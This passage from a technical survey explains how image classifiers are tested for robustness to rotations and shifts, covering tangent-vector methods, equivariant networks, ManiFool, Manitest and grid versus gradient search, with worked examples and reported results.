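|---|---|---|
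| Margin at (1, 0) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Gradient at (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tangential part of the gradient | 0 | 0 |
| First-order distance, any direction | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Actual distance to the boundary | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Margin after rotating by 30° | 0.36 | 0.066 |
| Margin after rotating by 40° | 0.36 | −0.034 |

The boundary of f is a circle of radius 0.8 inside the orbit. No rotation reaches it, but an inward step of 0.2 does, and any further inward step changes the label. The boundary of g is the vertical line x₁ = 0.8, which crosses the orbit. After a rotation by θ, the margin is cos θ − 0.8, which reaches zero at 36.9 degrees.

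At the starting point, the gradients of f and g both point straight outwards, so neither has a tangential component. Someone who looked only at the gradient there could not tell a fully invariant classifier from one that fails at 36.9 degrees.

The second derivative along the orbit does distinguish f from g. It is the sum of two terms. The first measures how the gradient changes in the tangent direction. The second is the dot product of the gradient with the orbit's curvature vector, which here is (−1, 0), pointing inwards. For f the terms are 2 and −2, which cancel. For g they are 0 and −1, so the margin is roughly 0.2 − θ²/2 and the estimated crossing is at 36.2 degrees. The normal part of the gradient therefore affects even a search that stays on the orbit, because the orbit curves into the normal directions.

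Whether a search finds a failure also depends on where it starts. A search up to 30 degrees either way from (1, 0) finds no failure of g, although g is not invariant. The same search started 20 degrees further round the circle finds a crossing after 17 degrees. The margin at that starting point is 0.140 and falls at a rate of 0.342 per radian, which gives a first-order estimate of 23 degrees.

A straight step along the tangent can leave the orbit and change the label, even when the classifier is invariant. For example, the margin 1.44 − x₁² − x₂² is invariant to rotation and positive inside a circle of radius 1.2. A tangent step of length 0.67 from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.67), which is 1.204 from the origin, so the label changes. An invariant classifier's gradient is normal to the orbit, but a large enough step can cross the boundary without pointing in a normal direction.

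In real pictures, symmetry can produce zero slopes. If the left and right halves of a centred 8 are mirror images, rotating it by the same angle to the left or right produces two pictures that mirror each other. A classifier that gives mirror images the same scores, which training on mirrored copies encourages, has the same margin on both. A graph of the margin against the angle is then symmetric about zero, and if it is smooth, its slope there is zero. The margin may still fall as the 8 rotates away from upright in either direction.

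### Early methods built on tangent vectors

Simard and colleagues introduced tangent vectors to digit recognition in order to improve classifiers. For each training picture, *Tangent Prop* computes how fast the network's outputs change along the chosen tangent vectors and adds the squares of these rates to the ordinary training loss as a penalty. Training then pushes the rates towards zero at the training pictures, without generating rotated or shifted copies.

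Simard and colleagues tested the method on 480 black-and-white digits, using training sets of 10 to 320 digits and the tangent vectors for horizontal and vertical shifts. They report better generalisation than with ordinary training. In a second experiment, a small network learned a function with one input and three flat stretches. It reached a stable result after 1,300 passes through the data with the penalty, compared with 8,000 when trained on extra points placed along the flat stretches. Overall, the penalty method needed about a tenth of the computation.

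The other method, tangent distance, compares a new digit with stored examples. Ordinary pixel distance can place a slanted 9 closer to a slanted 4 than to an upright 9. Tangent distance replaces both digits with the flat surfaces spanned by their tangent vectors and measures the shortest distance between those surfaces. Simard and colleagues used seven vectors, for the two shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of stretching and line thickness. Changing the line thickness is not a transformation of coordinates, so tangent methods are not limited to groups.

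On digits from US mail envelopes, switching from pixel distance to tangent distance lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's error rate from 5.7% to 2.5%. Two members of the research group also had a 2.5% error rate when they labelled the test set themselves. On a larger set, the switch lowered the classifier's error rate from 2.4% to 1.1%, but people mislabelled only about 0.2% of a small sample of that set.

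In one illustration, Simard and colleagues shifted a 3 sideways and compared it with ten stored digits. Matching by pixel distance began to misclassify it as an 8 or a 5 once the shift exceeded two pixels, while matching by tangent distance was correct up to five. Local invariance helped well beyond the tiny shifts for which the tangent approximation is exact. They wanted the invariance to remain local so that rotation would not make a 6 match a 9.

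As the function g shows, a network could reduce the *Tangent Prop* penalty to zero at every training picture and still change its label when a picture is rotated by 37 degrees. The penalty may even make such a failure harder to find, because a search that follows the slope from a training picture would start where the slope is almost zero.

### Random noise and the normal space

A CIFAR10 photograph has 3 tangent dimensions under rotations and shifts, which leaves 3,069 normal ones. Simard and colleagues note that a family of transformations with n parameters gives at most n tangent dimensions, so three is the maximum here. A uniform disc on a plain background has fewer, because turning it about its centre does not change the image. Projective transformations, with eight parameters, still leave 3,064 normal dimensions.

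Random pixel noise spreads evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, so on average the 3 tangent dimensions contain 3/3,072, or 1/1,024, of its squared length. The tangential part is therefore typically 1/32 of the noise's total length. Noise tests almost only normal directions, so a classifier that withstands it may still fail under a slight rotation.

A change in a normal direction isn't necessarily dangerous, however. The gradient is a single direction in a 3,072-dimensional space, and random noise typically has only 1/√3072, or 1.8%, of its length along it, which is why noise barely moved the horse photograph's margin in the earlier example.

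By the same arithmetic, a random change would be almost perpendicular to the orbit, so finding that a pixel-space attack is too shows little. A more informative test is whether the attack's tangential part is clearly shorter or longer than 1/32 of its length. The same baseline applies to the gradient. If its tangential part were exactly 1/32 of its length, the horse photograph's distance to the boundary within the tangent space would be 32 × 1.62 ≈ 52, close to the largest distance that two CIFAR10 pictures can have. The high failure rates that Engstrom and colleagues found suggest that real networks either have more tangential slope than this or lose their margin because the orbit bends.

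Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, made a similar split with a different surface. They start from the observation that natural images lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions than the pixel space, called the image manifold. They approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, and divided PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples from MNIST and CIFAR10, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the label, while the part along the manifold hardly affected the scores. Attacks restricted from the start to perpendicular directions found failures much closer to the original image than attacks restricted to directions along the manifold.

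Their explanation is that training evaluates a network only on natural images, so the boundary can lie very close to the manifold and bend slightly to either side of each training picture, with a steep gradient pointing away from the manifold. Adversarial training then deepens these dents, which increases the distance to the boundary off the manifold but changes the distance along it very little. This agrees with the CIFAR10 results of Engstrom and colleagues, where ℓ∞ training did not improve accuracy under the worst rotation, but it doesn't explain why the same training made MNIST networks much worse under shifts.

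The image manifold is much larger than an orbit because it also contains the changes that lead from one object to another. In one MNIST example, the attack turns an 8 into a 2, and the component of the attack along the manifold darkens strokes to open the two loops. No rotation or shift opens a loop, so this change is largely normal to the orbit. The normal space therefore includes both noise that nobody notices and edits that change what a picture shows, so not every boundary crossing there is a failure.

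### Pixel attacks on equivariant models

If the orbit of an invariant classifier has no crossings, an attacker might still hope to gain something by combining a rotation with pixel noise. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, prove that this is useless. For a classifier, their definition of robustness requires that

f(φ(h, x + δ)) = f(x)

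for every transformation h in the group and every change δ of size at most ε. If f is invariant, the left-hand side equals f(x + δ), and h drops out. The classifier is robust in this wider sense exactly when it is robust to δ alone. Every successful attack that uses noise and a rotation has a counterpart of the same size that uses only noise.

The general version covers equivariant models, whose outputs should transform with the input. For example, if a drone's camera turns, a path predicted from its footage should turn too. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore undo the transformation on the output before comparing it with the original prediction. For an equivariant model, the transformation and its reversal cancel in the same way.

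They also replace the pixel distance between x and x′ with the smallest pixel distance between x and any transformed copy of x′. If the group is wrap-around shifts, the two striped pictures from the previous section have distance zero. A proof that an invariant classifier resists all pixel changes up to ε also covers every transformed copy of the changed pictures.

For a classifier that isn't invariant, combining the two kinds of change can reduce the step needed to cross the boundary. In the plane, crossing the boundary of g from (1, 0) takes a step of 0.2, but after a rotation by 30 degrees, a step of 0.066 is enough. An ordinary pixel attack on such a model still proves a failure when it succeeds, as Schuchardt and colleagues point out, because it is the special case in which h does nothing. However, it may miss failures that need both changes.

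The result depends on exact equivariance and on a task that really has the symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues note that image interpolation can break exact equivariance, and that handwritten digit recognition isn't symmetric under full rotations. Quarter turns of a square image keep equivariance exact. The paper's main experiments use point clouds, molecules and graphs, which don't involve interpolation.

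If a model is invariant to mirroring and a picture is its own mirror image, the gradient at that picture has the same symmetry. An attack that starts there and follows gradients therefore produces only symmetric pictures. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* for finite groups whose actions preserve lengths. They were trying to recover training pictures from a network's weights, and their results often drifted towards symmetric, poor-quality images. An attack confined to symmetric pictures would likewise miss the nearest failure if that failure were asymmetric. Adding a little random noise at the start breaks the symmetry, and many versions of PGD already do this.

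### Does equivariance protect against pixel attacks?

Nothing so far suggests that invariance should make a network more robust to pixel changes, since it fixes the slope in 3 directions and leaves the other 3,069 free. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue, with theory and experiments, that equivariant layers improve this robustness.

Their first theorem is that if the group action preserves lengths, the margin's gradient has the same length at every point of an orbit. This is correct for an invariant classifier, and it means that m / ‖∇m‖, a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, is also constant along the orbit. The theorem does not imply that this distance is large.

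Wang and colleagues also equate this length with that of the steepest gradient in a neighbourhood of the orbit, which they need for CLEVER, a method for estimating the smallest successful perturbation. This doesn't follow, because the gradient of f in the plane has length 2 everywhere on the orbit but 2.4 at a distance of 0.2 outside it.

The second theorem splits a perturbation δ into a tangential part δ_G and a perpendicular part δ_⊥, and claims that

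‖∇f(x + δ_⊥) − ∇f(x)‖ ≫ ‖∇f(x + δ_G) − ∇f(x)‖.

In the theorem, ≫ means that the gradient changes much more when the input leaves the orbit than when it moves along the tangent. The theorem doesn't define how much more, or how the lengths of δ_⊥ and δ_G should compare.

Simple invariant functions violate this inequality. The gradient of x₁² + x₂² − 0.64 is (2x₁, 2x₂), so a step of 0.2 in any direction, tangential or normal, changes the gradient by 0.4. The inequality is reversed for √(x₁² + x₂²) − 0.8, which has the same boundary. Its gradient always has length 1 and points away from the origin, so a normal step from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0) leaves the gradient unchanged, while a tangential step of 0.2 from (1, 0) changes it by 0.197.

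The proof has two errors. It treats x + δ_G as a point on the orbit, although a straight step leaves a curved orbit. It then infers from the gradient's constant length that the gradient hardly changes, but the gradient turns as the input moves round the orbit. At (0, 1) on the unit circle, for example, the gradient of f is (0, 2) instead of (2, 0).

Even a corrected theorem would reveal little about failures, since it concerns changes in the gradient and not boundary crossings. For example, the gradient of g = x₁ − 0.8 is constant, yet a normal step of 0.2 still reaches the boundary. The theorem also gives no information about the rotation-equivariant layers in the experiments, which use only the four quarter turns. An orbit then consists of at most four separate pictures, so it has no tangent directions and δ_G is always zero.

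The experiments therefore have to be judged on their own. They use PGD and the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full permitted amount in a single step. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR10 for the ten-layer network made entirely of equivariant layers and for an ordinary convolutional network with adversarial training.

| Network | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 | FGSM, 0.05 | PGD, 0.05 |
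|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant, no adversarial training | 67.09 | 52.37 | 60.23 | 37.80 |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 66.1 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 42.1 |

Coming this close to adversarial training without using any attacked pictures would be remarkable. But at a radius of 0.10, the equivariant network has 44.93% accuracy under FGSM and only 12.46% under PGD. On the 100-class CIFAR100 dataset, Wang and colleagues compared a standard network with networks that had equivariant branches alongside an ordinary one. Under PGD at radius 0.01, accuracy was 2.49% for the standard network, 21.34% with a scale branch, 24.72% with a rotation branch and 29.62% with both. At radius 0.04, the network with both had 6.04% accuracy.

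Other results don't fit the idea that equivariance itself provides the protection. The scale branch helped here but did harm on the corrupted CIFAR10 images, where only one of the four equivariant designs tested beat the standard network. The designs also differ in how they combine their features, which may partly explain the gains.

Wang and colleagues report no attack stronger than PGD and don't state how many steps it took. They list reliance on small datasets and common ℓp attacks among the paper's limitations. The lack of stronger attacks matters more than usual here because networks without adversarial training have often seemed robust until someone tried a better attack. At radius 0.05, replacing FGSM with PGD lowers the equivariant network's accuracy by 22 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by 15, so a single gradient step underestimates the equivariant network's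 weakness more. More steps, repeated random starts or AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, might lower its accuracy further, so for now the reported figures are upper limits on its robustness.

Exact invariance to quarter turns also does not protect a classifier against small rotations. The function x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ − 0.7 on the plane has the same value after every quarter turn. At (1, 0), the margin is 0.3 and its slope under rotation is zero, but a rotation of 25.4 degrees, which is within the usual search range of 30 degrees, brings the margin to zero.

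## Following gradients along the orbit

A search can start at the unaltered picture and keep moving along the orbit in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, until the label changes. ManiFool, by Kanbak and colleagues, searches this way for the smallest transformation that changes the label. It needs a measure of size that can compare, for example, a rotation of 8 degrees with a shift of 2 pixels.

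### Measuring distance along the orbit

Comparing the parameters directly doesn't work, because degrees and pixels are different units and the same shift can alter one picture far more than another. The ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed pictures takes the picture into account, but it stops growing too soon. If a white square 10 pixels wide on a black background shifts sideways by 10 pixels, it no longer overlaps its old position, so 200 pixels change by 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √200, about 14.1. A 20-pixel shift also changes 200 pixels, so the distance is the same. Fawzi and Frossard object that a classifier that still recognises an object after a large movement is more robust than one that copes only with a slight one, and should score higher.

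They therefore measure the path that the picture traces through pixel space as the transformation grows from nothing to its full size. If γ(t) is the transformation reached at time t, with t running from 0 to 1, the length of the path is

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖d/dt x_γ(t)‖ dt,

where x_γ(t) is the transformed picture. A program approximates this by applying the transformation in many small steps and adding up the ℓ2 distances between successive pictures. Each time the white square moves by one pixel, ten pixels turn white in front of it and ten turn black behind it, which adds √20, or about 4.5. The path for the 10-pixel shift therefore has length 45, and the path for the 20-pixel shift has length 89.

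Several paths can lead to the same transformation, since a picture can turn first and shift afterwards or do both together. The distance d(e, τ) is the length of the shortest path from the identity e to the transformation τ, which mathematicians call the geodesic distance. Fawzi and Frossard define the invariance score of a classifier on a picture x as

Δ(x) = min d(e, τ) / ‖x‖, with the minimum over all τ that change the label.

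Averaging the scores of many pictures gives a score for the whole classifier. A higher score means a longer path before the label changes. The white square has norm 10, so a shift of 2.2 pixels corresponds to a score of 1. For a vertical bar 2 pixels wide, a sideways shift of one pixel gives the same score.

A score does not correspond to any fixed angle or shift. Fine detail lengthens the path, and a bright background increases the norm but not the path length, so scores are hard to compare between datasets. Engstrom and colleagues consider the measure harder to interpret than limits in degrees and pixels.

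### Manitest: spreading outward over a grid

Fawzi and Frossard's search, Manitest, covers the parameters with a regular grid. The grid points are 0.5 pixels apart for shifts, 9 degrees for rotation and 0.1 for the scale factor. Manitest explores the grid by fast marching, a relative of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

At the start, the identity has distance 0 and every other grid point has distance infinity. The program takes the point with the smallest provisional distance, makes that distance final and classifies the corresponding picture. If the label has changed, the search ends, and the distance divided by ‖x‖ is the score. Otherwise the program updates the provisional distances of the neighbouring points and repeats. Fast marching considers routes along the grid lines, as Dijkstra's algorithm does, but also routes that pass between two grid points whose distances are final, where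 it estimates the distance by interpolation.

Because the program finishes points in order of distance, the first label change it finds is the nearest one on the grid, but it can still miss a nearer one between grid points. The distances are also approximate. They are guaranteed to approach the true distances as the grid gets finer only if a small step covers the same distance in every parameter direction, which is not generally true of image transformations. Fawzi and Frossard nevertheless found the estimates accurate in practice when the grid was fine enough.

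Manitest needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works on classifiers without useful gradients. On MNIST, under combined shifts, rotations and scaling, a linear support vector machine scored 0.6, one with a more flexible radial kernel 1.1, and a two-layer convolutional network 1.5. A scattering network, which uses fixed filters designed for stability under deformation, scored 1.6. Its test error of 0.8% was close to the convolutional network's 0.7%, but it tolerated shifts alone better, scoring 2.1 against 1.7. Adding randomly transformed digits to the training set raised the radial-kernel machine's score by around 50%, to above the score of the convolutional network trained without them.

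On CIFAR10, adding a third layer to a convolutional network lowered its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased its invariance score. Still, for pictures with average or lower scores, the transformation that fooled the three-layer network was hardly visible. Scores were generally much lower than on MNIST, which Fawzi and Frossard take as a sign that invariance is harder to achieve on photographs. Part of the difference may come from the norm, since photographs seldom have as much black background as digits.

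The drawback of Manitest is that the computation it needs grows rapidly with the number of parameters. A search that reaches ten grid steps in each direction covers 21² = 441 points for two parameters, but 21⁶, or about 86 million, for the six parameters of an affine transformation. Fawzi and Frossard used groups with at most four parameters, and every search found a label change before reaching their limit of 50,000 iterations.

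### ManiFool: following the slope

ManiFool follows a single path instead of searching a grid. It considers one wrong label l at a time and tries to reduce the score difference g_l(x) = f_orig(x) − f_l(x), where f_orig is the score of the original label. The margin is the smallest of these differences.

Each iteration begins by choosing a direction. Let J be the matrix whose columns are the tangent vectors at the current picture. The direction is

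û = −J⁺∇g_l(x), where J⁺ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

is the pseudoinverse of J. This is the tangent projection from the previous section, except that û lists a change in each transformation parameter instead of a change in each pixel.

The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ puts the parameters on a common scale. Suppose the tangent vector for rotation has length 20 per radian, the one for a sideways shift has length 4 per pixel, and the two are perpendicular. Suppose also that the score difference falls by 3 per radian and by 0.6 per pixel. A search that followed these slopes would mostly turn the picture. With angles in degrees, the slope for rotation would be only 0.052 per degree, and the same search would mostly shift the picture. The factor divides each slope by the squared length of its tangent vector, giving 3/400 = 0.0075 radians and 0.6/16 = 0.0375 pixels. Either change moves the picture by 0.15 in pixel space, whatever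 the unit of angle.

The program then sets the length of the step:

uᵢ = λᵢ û/‖û‖ + γuᵢ₋₁.

A line search chooses λᵢ so that the score difference falls as far as possible. The second term, called momentum, adds a fixed fraction γ of the previous step. Kanbak and colleagues found that both additions made the search more accurate and less likely to get stuck. *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (Kanbak, 2017), a master's thesis on an earlier version of ManiFool, explains why a constant step performed poorly. Large steps sometimes moved the picture away from the boundary, and small ones took too many iterations. That version therefore tries a range of step lengths, runs all the resulting pictures through the network together and keeps the best.

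A straight step along the tangent would leave the orbit, so the program converts uᵢ into an actual transformation. A 3 by 3 matrix can represent any projective transformation, including rotations, shifts and affine maps. Each parameter has a generator, a matrix G_j that describes how the movement begins. For rotation its rows are (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The new transformation is

τᵢ = exp(Σ uⱼGⱼ), where exp(X) = I + X + X²/2 + X³/6 + …

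and uⱼ is the j-th entry of uᵢ. For a rotation, the infinite sum gives exactly the usual matrix of sines and cosines. The first two terms alone would not. For an angle of 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees, they would turn the picture by 26.6 degrees and enlarge it by 12%.

The program applies the transformation, classifies the result and starts the next iteration from it. A run ends as soon as the label changes, even if the new label is not the target l. It returns the combined transformation from all its steps.

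The program repeats the procedure for other target labels. Trying all 999 wrong labels for an ImageNet photograph would be slow, so it uses only those with the highest scores on the original picture. It then returns the transformation with the shortest path.

Computing these lengths by fast marching would bring back the grid's computational load. Kanbak and colleagues instead measure the direct path. They use the matrix logarithm to convert the final transformation back into a single vector, then follow that vector in small steps. This path need not be the shortest, but Kanbak found a correlation of 0.9988 between the two methods on 600 random shifts of MNIST digits. The direct estimate was 0.11 lower on average, against a mean normalised distance of 2.52, because adding up straight steps underestimates the length of a curve. The comparison did not include rotations or any larger group.

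### ManiFool against Manitest on MNIST

Kanbak and colleagues ran both searches on 1,000 MNIST training images and a network with two convolutional layers. ManiFool had at most 50 iterations per run. The table gives the average invariance score and the average time per image on a server without a graphics processor.

| Transformations | Parameters | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
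|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shift | 3 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shift | 3 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Rotation, scaling and shift | 4 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

In this comparison, a lower score means a better search. The invariance score is defined by the shortest path to a label change, so any label change a search finds gives an upper limit on the score, apart from errors in measuring the path. Both searches tested the same network, so the one with the lower score came closer to the true minimum. A high score is evidence that a classifier is invariant only if the search was good enough to find a short path where one existed.

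Manitest found shorter paths than ManiFool on average for all four groups, but the gap narrowed from 9% for shifts to under 1% for the four-parameter group. Manitest was also as fast as ManiFool for shifts, so there was no reason to prefer ManiFool there. With three or four parameters, ManiFool was between 5 and 10 times as fast as Manitest.

Manitest, like ManiFool, gives only an upper limit on the true minimum, so a 1% gap between them does not show that ManiFool was within 1% of that minimum. Kanbak observed that ManiFool sometimes found a shorter path than Manitest when a label change lay between grid points. A finer grid would find more of these label changes but require more computation.

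The thesis version of ManiFool changed the label on only 60.7% of MNIST digits using shifts, but on 96% using similarity transformations and just over 99% using affine or projective ones. The thesis averages its scores over successful searches only, which probably makes the network look less robust than it is, since digits on which the search fails are likely to need longer paths. Even on the digits where it succeeded, ManiFool's average path under similarity transformations was 25% longer than Manitest's. The later version came much closer to Manitest, but Kanbak and colleagues give no success rates for it.

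### Larger networks and fine-tuning

ManiFool was fast enough to test networks trained on ImageNet. Kanbak and colleagues used 5,000 validation images to compare AlexNet with networks from two families of deeper convolutional networks, three ResNets and three VGGs. Within each family, the invariance score rose with the number of layers. Depth was not the only factor, since ResNet-18 scored lower than VGG-16, which has fewer layers. Parameter count did not explain the differences either, since VGG-16 has more parameters than ResNet-50 but was less invariant.

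They also measured how often random transformations of a given path length change the label. According to the paper's supplementary material, the program generates each transformation by picking a random direction in the tangent space and moving the picture that way until the path has the required length. If the picture stops changing first, for instance because it has been enlarged until only one colour is left, the program tries another direction. A network's random-transformation score is the path length at which at least half of the transformed pictures have a new label.

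Depth helped here too, and the two scores were correlated across networks. But the order of the networks was not exactly the same for both scores, because ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks under random transformations. Scores for single pictures vary widely. Among the 30 successful searches on ResNet-18 in the supplementary material, path lengths range from 0.03 to 7.47.

In the last experiment, Kanbak and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 and trained it for five more passes through the data at half the learning rate. For these passes they used pictures that ManiFool had altered with affine transformations until their labels changed. One comparison network had five more passes on ordinary pictures. Another trained on random affine transformations whose path length equalled the median for ManiFool's pictures. The table shows the invariance score on 5,000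 test images after the first pass.

| Training | Invariance score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.13 |
| One more pass, ordinary pictures | 1.10 |
| One more pass, random transformations | 1.55 |
| One more pass, ManiFool transformations | 1.78 |

Random transformations alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain. The remaining advantage may be overstated, because ManiFool both produced the training pictures and measured the result. A network could learn to defeat this particular search without becoming much more robust. The test with random transformations doesn't have this problem. In that test, fine-tuning with ManiFool reduced the rate of changed labels by more than 20% at a path length of 2.5. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures fell by 0.6%.

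### Where the search goes wrong

Like any method that moves downhill, ManiFool can stop in a local minimum, a point where every small change of parameters raises the score difference although the label hasn't changed. Kanbak found that this happened mainly when the transformation had few parameters. A search over shifts can move in only two independent directions, while an affine search can move in six. Momentum can get the search out of a shallow minimum, but not a deep one. The thesis version could also oscillate between two target labels whose gradients pointed in opposite directions, because it chose the nearest target again at every iteration. The later version prevents this by keeping one target for the whole run.

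The search can also stall where the function is flat along the orbit. The function g = x₁ − 0.8 from the previous section changes sign after a rotation of 36.9 degrees, but its slope along the orbit is zero at the starting point (1, 0). This makes û zero, so the step formula divides zero by zero and gives no direction. A small random rotation before the first iteration would get the search moving. On MNIST, however, Engstrom and colleagues found large flat regions in the loss as a function of rotation and shift, and a small random start may not lead out of those.

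Even a successful search may not return the shortest path. Suppose the margin falls steadily when a picture turns left and reaches zero at 25 degrees. When the picture turns right, the margin first rises slightly and then drops to zero at 8 degrees. The initial slope leads the search to the left, so it would probably report the failure at 25 degrees and miss the one at 8. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which an ImageNet classifier fails often form several separate intervals, so the search has many chances to make this mistake on real photographs. The line search can also lengthen the path. It chooses the step that lowers the score difference most, so the last step may go well beyond the boundary, and the published algorithm does not step back afterwards.

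Interpolation adds another error. The published algorithm transforms each picture to produce the next, so in a literal implementation blur would accumulate with each iteration. To avoid this, Kanbak's thesis recommends combining all the steps into one transformation and applying it to the original picture.

Engstrom and colleagues found many local optima in the loss, so they argue that nobody can tell how close ManiFool comes to the result of an exhaustive search. They also say its fine-tuning appears less effective than their own method, which trains on the worst of ten random transformations, and they blame the difficulty of following gradients over rotations and shifts. Their evidence comes from a simpler gradient search, without ManiFool's projection or line search, so it does not show how often ManiFool itself fails.

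The MNIST comparison partly answers the objection, because the average gap from a grid search on a small network was small. There is no such comparison for the ImageNet networks, because Kanbak and colleagues considered Manitest too slow and ran only ManiFool. If ManiFool gets stuck more often on some networks than on others, those networks will seem more invariant than they are. The random transformations, which don't rely on gradients, independently support the finding that deeper networks are more invariant. The finer differences between architectures are less certain, especially between the VGG networks and the larger ResNets, where the two measures disagree.

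## Grid search, random sampling and why gradients often fail

ManiFool looks for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label. Engstrom and colleagues instead fixed a range of transformations and compared how many failures gradient search, grid search and random sampling found within it. Gradient search found the fewest failures on every network they tested, even though it uses the most information about the network.

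### Three searches over the same range

The gradient search adjusts the three parameters θ, δu and δv:

1. Pick a random angle and shift within the range and apply them to the original picture.
2. Run the network and compute how fast the loss changes with each parameter.
3. Move the parameters a short step in the direction that raises the loss, and bring back any parameter that has left the range.
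4. Transform the original picture with the new parameters and return to step 2, for 200 steps in all.

Bilinear interpolation lets the chain rule carry the gradient from the pixel values back to the angle and the shifts. Each gradient step is 1% of the parameter range. Since 200 full-length steps are enough to cross that range, the distance the search can travel doesn't explain its failures.

The grid has 5 equally spaced shifts along each axis and 31 equally spaced angles, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations. For MNIST and CIFAR10, the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles are 2 degrees apart. The program classifies all 775 versions of a picture and records a failure if any gets a wrong label.

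Worst-of-k draws k transformations at random from the range and keeps the one with the highest loss. Like grid search, it needs only the network's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues used k = 10.

A correctly classified version of an image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. Suppose that, for one transformation, a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 and every other label less than 0.20. It classifies this version correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. For another transformation, it gives the correct label 0.45 and a wrong label 0.50, so it misclassifies the image with a loss of only 0.80. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) therefore ranks every misclassified version above every correctly classified one and uses the loss only to break ties.

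### Accuracy under each search

The table gives accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a more effective search. "One random" applies a single random transformation to each picture.

| Network | Unaltered | One random | Gradient | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
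| CIFAR10, ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |

On the ordinary CIFAR10 network, the grid found a failure for 97% of the pictures the network originally classified correctly. Worst-of-10 reached about 78% and the gradient search about 32%. The gradient search ran the network 200 times per picture, forwards and backwards, while worst-of-10 ran it ten times, forwards only.

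On that network, the gradient search did no better than a single random transformation. This is odd, because a search that starts at a random transformation and climbs should end with a loss at least as high as the one it started with. A fixed step size may sometimes have made it overshoot a failure, or the two figures may come from slightly different measurements. An ImageNet network trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures had 66.05% accuracy under the gradient search, slightly above its 65.96% on unaltered pictures. Grid search reduced its accuracy to 32.90%.

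A weak search can also rank networks in the wrong order. On MNIST, gradient search makes an ℓ∞-trained network look slightly more robust to rotations and shifts than an ordinary one, while grid search shows it to be less robust. On CIFAR10, accuracy under gradient search is 62.69% for the ordinary network and 33.24% for the ℓ∞-trained one, but under grid search the ℓ∞-trained network does slightly better. Perhaps ℓ∞ training smooths the loss so that gradients become more useful, which would make failures easier to find without making the network any less reliable.

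Yang and colleagues also found most failures with the grid. However, they used gradient steps successfully during training, where a search needs to supply useful examples but doesn't have to find the worst transformation of each picture.

### Many low peaks

Like ManiFool, this gradient search can stop at a local optimum before the label changes. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few random images against rotation angle and sideways shift, and many of the peaks were low.

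Suppose that, for rotation alone, the loss peaks at −22, −5, 12 and 27 degrees, with valleys at −14, 4 and 20. Only the peak at −22 is high enough to change the label, and the network fails between −24 and −20 degrees. A gradient search reaches that peak only if it starts between −30 and −14, which is 16 of the 60 degrees searched, so it succeeds 27% of the time. A single random draw lands in the failing interval 7% of the time, and at least one of ten draws does so 50% of the time. A grid with 2-degree spacing always finds the failing interval, because it tests −24, −22 and −20.

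MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks, but the search can stall in their large flat regions. Part of this flatness may come from the loss function. With two labels, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. When the margin is 10, the loss changes by only about 0.00005 per unit of margin. If a rotation reduces the margin by a fifth, from 10 to 8, the loss rises by only 0.0003. A search that followed the margin itself would have a clearer slope there, but it could still get stuck on local peaks and valleys.

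Gradient searches in pixel space seldom have this difficulty. Engstrom and colleagues cite experiments by Madry and colleagues (2018) in which different local maxima had similar losses, so it hardly matters which one a search reaches. They suspect that local maxima are more of an obstacle over rotations and shifts because there are so few parameters. At a local maximum the loss must fall in every direction, which is more likely with three parameters than with 3,072. The size of the change probably matters too, since a large rotation moves parts of the picture across edges, and the loss can rise and fall at each one.

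Engstrom and colleagues plotted the failing angles for 50 random pictures from each dataset and found separate intervals of failure. Testing only the ends of a range is therefore not enough, because a picture that the network classifies correctly at 10 and 20 degrees may still fail at 15.

### How many random draws are enough

Random sampling isn't affected by the shape of the loss surface. If a share p of the search range gives a wrong label, each draw misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws find at least one failure with probability

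1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

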